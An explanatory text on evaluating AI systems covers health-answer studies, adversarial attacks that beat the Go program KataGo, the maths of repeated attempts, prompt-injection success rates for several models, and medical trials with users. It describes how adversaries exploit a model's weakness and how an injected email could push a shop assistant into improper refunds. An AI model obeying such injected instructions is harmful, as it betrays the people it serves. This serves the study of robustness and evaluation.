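The two 2026 academic studies report different levels of source support for health answers, but both could be right because they tested different kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues found that sources supported 94.8% of claims in a sample of only 74 overviews on trending topics. Agnoli and colleagues used thousands of long medical questions and estimated that sources supported 56.7% of cited statements, after correcting for a grader that was too strict.

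Agnoli and colleagues also found that well-supported overviews were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. Overviews without any citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. One possible reason is that the model answers health questions largely from its training and the links contribute little, which would be the opposite of what happened with the rocks. They note that deciding between the explanations would require testing Gemini with and without retrieval, the comparison in the first row of the table of changes above.

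### What a sample of overviews represents

By Google's count, more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews, so their error rate matters a great deal when assessing the AI answers people typically encounter. Ideally, people would grade the answers to a random sample of queries from Google's search logs. None of the three studies in the table of results did this. Grossman and colleagues had 5,000 real queries but did not grade the answers.

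The same numbers are a poor guide to the limit of what models can do, because they come from a system Google built to be fast and cheap. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the much older chatbots in HealthBench's original results. Overviews scored slightly higher on accuracy but lower than the best chatbots on completeness, probably because the overviews were shorter. To find out how well AI could answer health questions in September 2026, an evaluator would have to give the same 3,611 questions to that month's frontier models, with time to reason and room for a full answer.

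## A superhuman Go program beaten by adversarial play

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lost to a far weaker program while using much more computing power than it needs to beat any human. A shortage of computing power therefore doesn't explain its defeats, though it may explain some errors in AI Overviews.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory, and stones that the opponent completely encloses come off the board. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that tries out continuations before each move. The number of *visits* per move measures how much it searches. KataGo learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

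### KataGo's strength against people

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated how the strongest KataGo network of the time compared with human players. Without search, it played like a weak professional. Above 128 visits per move, it was stronger than any human. At 512 visits, its estimated rating was 4,500, while the world's top player had 3,845. By the formula Arena uses for chatbots, a 655-point lead means winning about 98% of games.

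The estimate relies on a chain of comparisons between programs. One of these programs, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The rating could easily be off by a hundred points or more, but KataGo's lead is large enough that it would still be ahead.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller network, the *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the weights. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning. The training took about a million games and between 10% and 14% of KataGo's training compute, depending on the estimate.

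Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game under the scoring rules for computer Go. After they blocked this with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost every game. They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It found a more serious weakness in how KataGo judges the safety of its own stones when they form a large ring. The table shows how often the second adversary beat KataGo without the rule.

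| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. The last two rates are imprecise. With 50 games, an observed rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 84%.

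The adversary plays normal Go badly. A member of the team who was a novice beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. (It chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have cost it some games.)

No single rating can describe these results. By the same formula, a player who wins 97.3% of games against KataGo should be rated about 620 points above it. That rating would make the adversary the strongest Go player in the world by a wide margin.

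People could learn the method too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. Other players used the method to beat several other top programs. People could therefore exploit the weakness without access to KataGo's network, although that access was important for discovering it.

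### Average strength, worst-case strength and strength after repair

Let $W(o)$ be KataGo's chance of beating opponent $o$. Its average strength is its expected result against opponents drawn from some ordinary population $D$, such as the players on a Go server. Its worst-case strength is its result against the most damaging opponent in $O_c$, the set of opponents that someone could train with a compute budget $c$:

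$$\text{average} = E_{o \sim D}[W(o)], \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{o \in O_c} W(o)$$

An evaluator can estimate a program's average performance from a sample of games. Its worst-case performance is harder to estimate, because a random sample of opponents will almost never include the most damaging one. Evaluators have to search for that opponent, and each successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

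To measure a program's strength after a repair, the evaluator has to recalculate the worst case after letting attackers train against the repaired version. Replaying the old attack takes much less compute but can give a very different result. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

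Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results of the ring attacks. Its last column compares the attacker's training compute with its target's.

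| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no repair) | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
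| Transformer | Not given | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The attackers also differed between 2023 and 2024, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat. A weak attack can also make a program look safer than it is. In the nine-round experiment, three of the attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained on, but the final attacker beat all of those versions. The relative compute for the transformer is high partly because Tseng and colleagues had trained it only briefly.

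The version of KataGo repaired over the nine rounds was only about 107 rating points weaker than the original in ordinary play, and still far stronger than any human.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. They call a system *human-robust* if an observer could never improve its result by letting a person of ordinary skill make some of its decisions. None of the repaired programs meets this standard, because an amateur could almost always avoid the mistake that loses them the game.

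*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) was another attempt, and it combined the two types of network. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid resisted ring positions better than a conventional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a newer KataGo network as its reference player, but no attack on that network appears to have been published.

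Researchers still have good reason to use KataGo to evaluate positions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses the May 2024 network from the table to decide who is winning in positions from games between strong players. This use depends on KataGo's average strength, because neither player was trying to exploit its weaknesses.

### A missing concept or a narrow gap?

Tseng and colleagues think that KataGo fails to represent ring shapes, a concept that amateurs easily learn. The best evidence is that the repairs generalised poorly. A person would see the variants that the attackers found over nine rounds as the same trick, and someone who could stop one could stop the rest. KataGo learned to stop each variant and then lost to the next. The transformer made the same mistake, even on an 11 by 11 board. Too little search does not fully explain the errors either. Wang and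 colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move every time.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is narrow. Rings are very rare in normal play, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in the years that enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo. When they compared positions with and without a complete ring, KataGo's assessment changed dramatically, although the positions differed by only a stone or two and the state of the game was almost the same. The difference appeared mainly in a few channels of one layer of the network, the same channels that the first repair had altered. More search sometimes helped too. With 500,000 visits instead of 1,600, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against an earlier adversary.

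The nine rounds of training also generalised to some extent. Two new attackers won 81% and 91% of games against the resulting program at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

A missing concept seems to explain KataGo's weakness to ring attacks better than a narrow gap does, because a narrow gap should have closed after so many examples. But KataGo rarely needs that concept. It beats everyone who plays normally, which would be hard to explain if it had never understood Go. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack unrelated to rings that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

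### The chance of success in repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant reads customers' emails, and a fraudster's email has a 0.5% chance of getting it to pay an improper refund. After 300 emails, the chance that at least one has worked is

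$$1 - 0.995^{300} \approx 78\%$$

The fraudster has an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 139 emails. An evaluator who reported only that the assistant resists 99.5% of attacks would give the shop a poor idea of its risk.

The formula fails if one attempt's result tells us something about the next. A more general version replaces $p$ with $p_j$, the chance that attempt $j$ succeeds given that all the earlier ones have failed:

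$$P_k = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1-p_j)$$

If some targets are much harder than others, $p_j$ falls over time. For example, suppose an attack always disrupts five of 100 tasks and never disrupts the other 95. Its success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred, whereas the simple formula predicts 99.4% after a hundred.

If the attacker learns, $p_j$ rises. The original ring adversary won none of its 50 games against the repaired KataGo, but after more training it won nearly half. With $p$ at zero, the simple formula would predict no successes however long the adversary kept trying.

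### Prompt injection in current language models

Language models are similarly vulnerable to prompt injection, the attack by hidden instructions described earlier. Developers now publish success rates for these attacks in the system cards for new models.

The table gives figures from four reports on such tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from the news site VentureBeat. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and two competitors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test behind those results to Gray Swan too.

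| Model and test | Safeguards | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | Not stated | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | On | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Off | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | Not stated | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
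| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Not stated | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan | Not stated | Not given | 16.5% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | Not stated | Not given | 20.0% after 15 |

The simple formula can be far off, as it was for Opus 4.5. From a single-attempt success rate of 4.7%, it predicts 38% after ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%. After a hundred, it predicts over 99%, but the measured rate was 63%. The general formula implies that each attempt from the 11th to the 100th had, on average, only about a 0.65% chance of success if all the earlier ones had failed. One likely reason is that early attempts succeeded against the easy targets, leaving the hard ones.

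The formula is also inaccurate in reverse. Applied to Opus 4.6's 78.6% without safeguards, it gives a single-attempt rate of about 0.8%, but the measured rate was 17.8%. We therefore can't use the 57.1% with safeguards to work out how often a single attack would get through.

Safeguards clearly helped Opus 4.6 operate a screen more safely, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. The benefit depends on the task and the model, as the figures for Opus 4.8 in the discussion of Project Vend also showed. All these rates assume that somebody is attacking, and they don't measure how often that happens in a given product.

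The same model can look secure or insecure depending on the task, so one rate cannot represent Claude Opus 4.6. A company that uses it only for coding in a restricted environment should look at the coding result, while one that lets it operate a screen should look at the other two. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 is also risky, because Gray Swan may have used different attacks. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are easier to compare because they took the same test, and Opus 5 was more resistant.

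The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the rule of three used earlier implies that attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also does not cover attacks that someone develops later by studying Opus 5.

AI developers often respond to new attacks as KataGo's developer did, by training on examples of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this a "standard but flawed defense". It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards, although experts can still break them consistently. To measure that kind of progress, an evaluator would have to record the time and computing power each successful attack took, as Tseng and colleagues did for Go.

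## Medical assistants tested alone and with people

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache wants it to succeed, unlike KataGo's opponents, but can still lower its score by leaving out an important symptom or ignoring good advice. Tests that give the model a complete description of the case miss both problems.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The Oxford study of health advice, which Kevin Roose criticised for using old models, was a randomised trial with 1,298 participants in Britain. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), the researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used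 their usual resources, which for most was a search engine.

Tested alone, the three models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models identified the condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search tools named the condition correctly more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

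Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This fits the results for naming the condition, where the models alone missed only 5% of cases, but it fits the results for deciding what to do much less well. The models alone chose the wrong action 44% of the time and the participants about 56%, so most of the participants' errors would probably have remained even if every participant had given the model the whole scenario.

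Newer models have replaced all three since the trial ran in late 2024. A newer model has little room to improve on 94.9% when given complete descriptions. It might ask better questions or cope better with incomplete descriptions, but only a test with people or with incomplete descriptions would show that.

### Where the conversations broke down

The team read about 30 of the conversations closely. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), describes three problems. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that participants couldn't tell apart. Science News adds that people tended to give information a little at a time and some ignored a correct diagnosis.

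These problems occur at different stages. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a participant gives the model enough information, $p_2$ the chance that the model then names the right condition, and $p_3$ the chance that the participant accepts it. Leaving aside people who would have known the answer anyway, the share who end up with the right condition is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

The headline result gives only the product, $P$. Suppose $p_2$ is 95%. If half of the participants give enough information and 73% of those who see the right answer accept it, $P$ is about 35%. If 80% give enough information but only 45% of those who see the right answer accept it, $P$ is about 34%. The most useful improvement would be a model that asks more questions in the first case and one that presents its conclusion more clearly in the second. Counting how often the right condition appears anywhere in the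 model's replies would distinguish the two cases, because it would appear in about 48% of conversations in the first and 76% in the second.

In one example from the transcripts, two people described the same subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek immediate medical attention. The other reported a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room.

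The difference between the two descriptions may matter more than it seems. Doctors treat a sudden onset as a warning sign of this kind of bleed, so if the second person left it out, the model lacked an important fact. A careful doctor would have asked about it. Chance may also have contributed to the difference in the model's answers, and sending each message 20 times would show how much of that difference came from the wording.

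### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also compared the participants' results with standard tests that involve no real users. Models that did well on those tests did less well when people used them. Some evaluations replace real users with simulated patients, which are language models playing a patient from a written scenario. This method is popular, but it is likely to miss the same problems that the standard tests miss.

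*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users were more predictable, cooperative and well organised than people. A simulated patient will probably mention its sensitivity to light, or at least confirm it when asked, and will tend to accept a sensible diagnosis. A person given the same scenario may not realise that the symptom matters, and may prefer their own theory. Simulated patients therefore raise $p_1$ and $p_3$ towards 100%, so the result depends mainly on $p_2$, which tests of the model alone already measure.

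Better models may not solve this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people, and more capable models did not reliably simulate people more realistically. Neither study concerns medicine, where the gap could be larger or smaller. Scripted, cooperative users are still useful for checking whether users caused a failure, as in the furniture shop, but the shop can't use them to predict how its real customers will fare.

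The Oxford participants were not real patients. Someone with a headache knows whether it came on suddenly, while a participant can answer only from the scenario. A frightened patient might describe the symptoms more carefully than a volunteer, or less clearly. The trial can't show which of these effects is larger.

### Physicians with GPT-4

Doctors might get more out of a model because they know which facts matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 physicians in the United States in late 2023. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference works, and half also had ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4.

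The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its adjusted score was 16 points higher than that of the physicians without it. The 16-point estimate is imprecise (2 to 30 points), partly because GPT-4 was run through the six cases only three times.

The researchers also refined a prompt in advance and gave GPT-4 each case in full. The physicians received no training in prompting, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. The 92% is therefore closer to what GPT-4 can achieve with careful prompting, and the 76% to what a hospital would see if it gave its doctors accounts without training.

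Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might have helped. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that physicians may have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. It points out that the trial tested none of these explanations, and that the confidence interval rules out a large benefit from access but not a modest one.

Ordinary access to a chatbot has helped in other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses, and those with GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus scored higher than those without. The benefit may also depend on how much the person already knows. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students took part, and 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a language model, compared with 32.4% without.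 In one case, no student in the control group found the right diagnosis, so a model had a lot of room to help.

### The same cases with a redesigned workflow

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave the same six cases to 70 other physicians, who used a customised GPT-4. A facilitator first showed them how to paste the whole case into it. In the AI-first group, physicians saw the model's assessment before writing their own. In the AI-second group, they answered the case on their own, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was supposed to make an independent assessment, compare it with theirs, and comment on the differences.

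The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. Everett and colleagues conclude that replacing a consumer chatbot with one customised for collaboration can meaningfully improve physicians' accuracy. But none of their groups used a consumer chatbot, so this conclusion depends on a comparison with the 2023 trial.

The trials are easy to compare in some respects. They used the same cases, answer format and scoring scheme. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both (a median of 74% in the first and an average of 75% in the second), as did GPT-4 alone (medians of 92% and 89.5%). However, the second trial had different physicians and graders, and may have used an updated version of GPT-4. Its physicians also had more experience with AI. About 9% had never used generative AI, whereas 20% of those with access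 to GPT-4 in the first trial had never used a language model.

Even if we ignore those differences, the advantage of the new workflow is uncertain. The AI-first group scored 9.9 points above the physicians without AI, with a margin of error of about 5.2 points. Ordinary access in 2023 gave a gain of 2 points, with a margin of 6. The estimated advantage of the new workflow over ordinary access is therefore

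$$(9.9 - 2) \pm \sqrt{5.2^2 + 6^2} \approx 8 \pm 8 \text{ points}$$

which extends from almost nothing to 16. For the AI-second group, the same calculation gives 5 ± 7 points, so that workflow might be no better than an ordinary chatbot.

The 75% baseline also complicates the comparison, because the second trial had no separate control group. The figure comes from the AI-second group's answers before they consulted the model. Those physicians then looked at each case again, and some might have improved their answers without AI. A group that reviewed its answers without it would show how much of the 6.8-point gain came from the second look.

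The AI-first group may have done well by largely adopting the model's answers. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% in this trial, and neither group of physicians beat it. If the AI-first group mostly copied, the workflow succeeded because the model received the whole case and physicians submitted its answer, rather than because it combined the strengths of physician and machine. The model's advice could also do harm. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the model, but fell in 12.

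Physicians also influenced the model. Although it was instructed to analyse each case independently, the model's list in the AI-second group included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the model went first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician in the other group had given for the same case only 3% of the time. A score for the model alone therefore doesn't measure how good its opinion will be after it has read a physician's diagnoses.

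The scoring may favour a model over a person. Twelve of the 19 points for each case are for findings that support or oppose three possible diagnoses, and only 4 are for the final diagnosis and next steps. A physician who knows the answer but writes brief notes under time pressure will lose points that GPT-4, which writes quickly, can earn. Comparing only the final diagnoses would show whether this explains much of GPT-4's lead.

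In the follow-up, physicians reached 85% on the same cases with a model that did about as well alone as before, so GPT-4's medical ability was probably not what held the 2023 group at 76%. But the follow-up physicians had the new prompt, the demonstration and more experience, and the trial can't show which of these helped.

### Patients with their own symptoms

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Google researchers, comes closer to isolating the effect of the interface. Starting in June 2025, the trial randomly assigned users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a symptom chatbot, which differed in their instructions. In all, 13,917 people completed a conversation about their own symptoms. The base version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and let the user lead, much like an ordinary chatbot. Two versions asked the standard questions doctors learn for taking a medical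 history, and two let the model choose its questions.

Breda and colleagues counted the chatbot as accurate if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the base version, by 27.57% on average. The versions with standard questions together scored 77.5%, and those that chose their own questions scored 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The base version therefore scored roughly 47% if the 27.57% is in percentage points, or 59% if it is a relative increase. On either reading, the list was much more accurate when the chatbot led the conversation.

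This supports the idea that missing information caused many of the failures in the Oxford trial. It is weaker evidence about ignored advice, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the participants believed or did afterwards. Only 1,228 people reported a usable diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it.

The comparison between versions may also be biased, because about 40,000 people enrolled but only 13,917 completed a conversation. If impatient people were more likely to abandon a long interview, those who remained in the interviewing groups may have given fuller answers than those in the base group. But the researchers also excluded conversations with too little information for a diagnosis, which probably removed some of the base version's worst results. Reporting how many people dropped out of each group would help show whether the first bias matters.

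The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of physicians who read the same conversations. But the physicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested another Google system, AMIE, in a Boston primary care clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, led the interview. A physician watched and could stop it for safety reasons, but never needed to. Eight weeks after the appointment, the final diagnosis in the patient's record matched one of AMIE's suggestions in 90% of cases.

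The clinic's doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so it could have influenced the diagnosis that later served as the correct answer. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE found its diagnoses similar in quality to the doctors', but judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study had no control group. It also excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and people whose primary language was not English, so it provides little evidence about some of the patients for whom bad advice might be most dangerous.

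AMIE's 90% in Boston isn't directly comparable with the Oxford participants' 34.5%, because it measures whether a list contained the right answer rather than what people concluded. AMIE also had a newer model, real patients and an interview that it led itself, so the difference can't be credited to the newer model alone. Testing GPT-4o with AMIE's instructions, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in an ordinary chat window, would help to show how much the model contributed. Newer models have since replaced those used in both Google studies.

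### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | Result | What the difference measures | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone and public with a model (Bean and colleagues) | 94.9% and under 34.5% | The loss between a complete description and a person's conclusion | Missing facts, poor replies and ignored advice |
| Physicians without and with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% and 76% | The effect of ordinary access | The quality of the model and the physicians' skill in using it |
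| Physicians before and after a second opinion (Everett and colleagues) | 75% and 82% | The effect of the whole workflow | The model's advice and the second look |
| User-led and model-led chats (Breda and colleagues) | 27.57% higher when the model led | The effect of the chatbot's instructions | The number of questions, their quality, and who finished the interview |

A cleaner test of an interface keeps the model and the type of user the same and changes only how the model presents its help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did this in radiology. It mainly compared physicians who all had GPT-4's help but saw its explanations in different formats, and the format affected their results.

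These comparisons leave open whether asking the right questions is part of a model's capability. The models in the Oxford trial did not need to ask anything when they received the full scenarios. The SymptomAI results suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash could conduct a useful interview when instructed to, so it had the skill under a definition of capability that allows for elicitation. Someone assessing ordinary health chatbots should still count a failure to ask as a failure, because few patients will instruct the chatbot to take a proper history.

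Some tests don't let the AI system ask for more information. In one, Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, choose one of four levels of urgency for each case. They reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, based on 64 responses to variants of just four cases.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the basic version of those four cases on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not on ChatGPT Health (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. When the cases read like a patient's own message and the models could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models answered the same messages with a single letter.

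Free answers thus appeared to make the models less safe, but every answer that counted as an underestimate had recommended seeing a doctor the same day. Also, 60% of the free answers told patients to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. Such advice may be sensible, but its effect depends on what the patient does next. To score it fairly, an evaluator needs at least one more turn of the conversation, with a real person who might not check.

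## METR's procedure for sorting failures

In the triage test, some failures came from the required answer format and others from the models, and it took a second study to begin to separate them. METR proposed a general procedure for doing this in its 2024 guidelines on elicitation. The guidelines are for safety testing, so the score should represent what a model could do with a plausible amount of extra work, which someone who stole the model or an ordinary user might later put in. Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it for this purpose, so most of the rules are meant to avoid underestimates.

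### Elicitation before sorting

The evaluators start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room to reason, and a way to manage long tasks. Then they run it on a *development set* of tasks, read the failed runs, and fix what they can. After making those fixes, they run it on a separate *test set* and report that score. They need two sets because a harness tuned to particular tasks will do better on those tasks than on others. The furniture shop could use 50 old refund requests for development and 200 others for the test.

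METR sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind | Meaning | METR's examples | Rule on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists and would work on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
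| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and leave what remains |

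In the shop, the failure of chats that ran out of tokens is a tradeoff, because an instruction to work faster would fix those chats but might cause mistakes in refunds that need a careful calculation.

METR also gives practical signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task can spot and correct the failure, and it recurs in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard a task is has a spurious failure, but one that errs in both directions has a real failure, because it judges difficulty poorly.

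Work on the development set can stop once the evaluators have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the top five is enough. An outside reviewer can then read the test transcripts. Each run that counts as failed needs a written explanation, and the failure must be real or a tradeoff. Its cause must also be new on the test set, one the evaluators had tried to fix, or one outside the top five. Warning signs include success on very hard tasks alongside failure on easy ones, and scores that vary widely when the same task is repeated.

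METR said in the guidelines that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It has since adopted much of the procedure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing a harness and fixing spurious failures on a small development set, then running each test task six times. So the procedure is workable, but two teams might sort the same failures differently. METR lists poor tooling as spurious and omitting earlier text to save space as a tradeoff. ARC-AGI-3's official harness discards reasoning, which could fit either category. Having two teams independently sort the same 100 transcripts would show how often they disagree.

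### Apple's puzzle experiments

A 2025 dispute is a good test of the scheme because critics offered a different excuse for almost every failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four types of puzzle that get harder as they get larger.

In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg available. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may not go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

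The models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move without using tools. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. They solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the models approached that size, they reasoned less, although they had tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop general reasoning abilities beyond a certain complexity.

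The same month, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. Long solutions exceeded the models' output limits. Models sometimes deliberately cut their answers short, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials to be conclusive.

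Apple's team later revised its paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and adding replies to its critics.

### Sorting the disputed failures

The output limit is the easiest objection to check. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the full list of moves takes about

$$T(n) \approx 10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. Thirteen disks need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek had. Failures from that size upwards are therefore spurious. Eight disks need only about 2,550, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit.

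Cutting an answer short with tokens left would also count as a spurious failure, since METR lists giving up early as an example. But the revised paper reports that at eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. If that is right, cutting answers short cannot explain most of those failures, because it would not cause a model to make an illegal move.

Shojaee and colleagues also tried some obvious fixes. They put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. They turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it still failed at eight disks. In METR's terms, these were honest attempts to remove a failure, and the fact that they didn't work is a reason to call the failure real.

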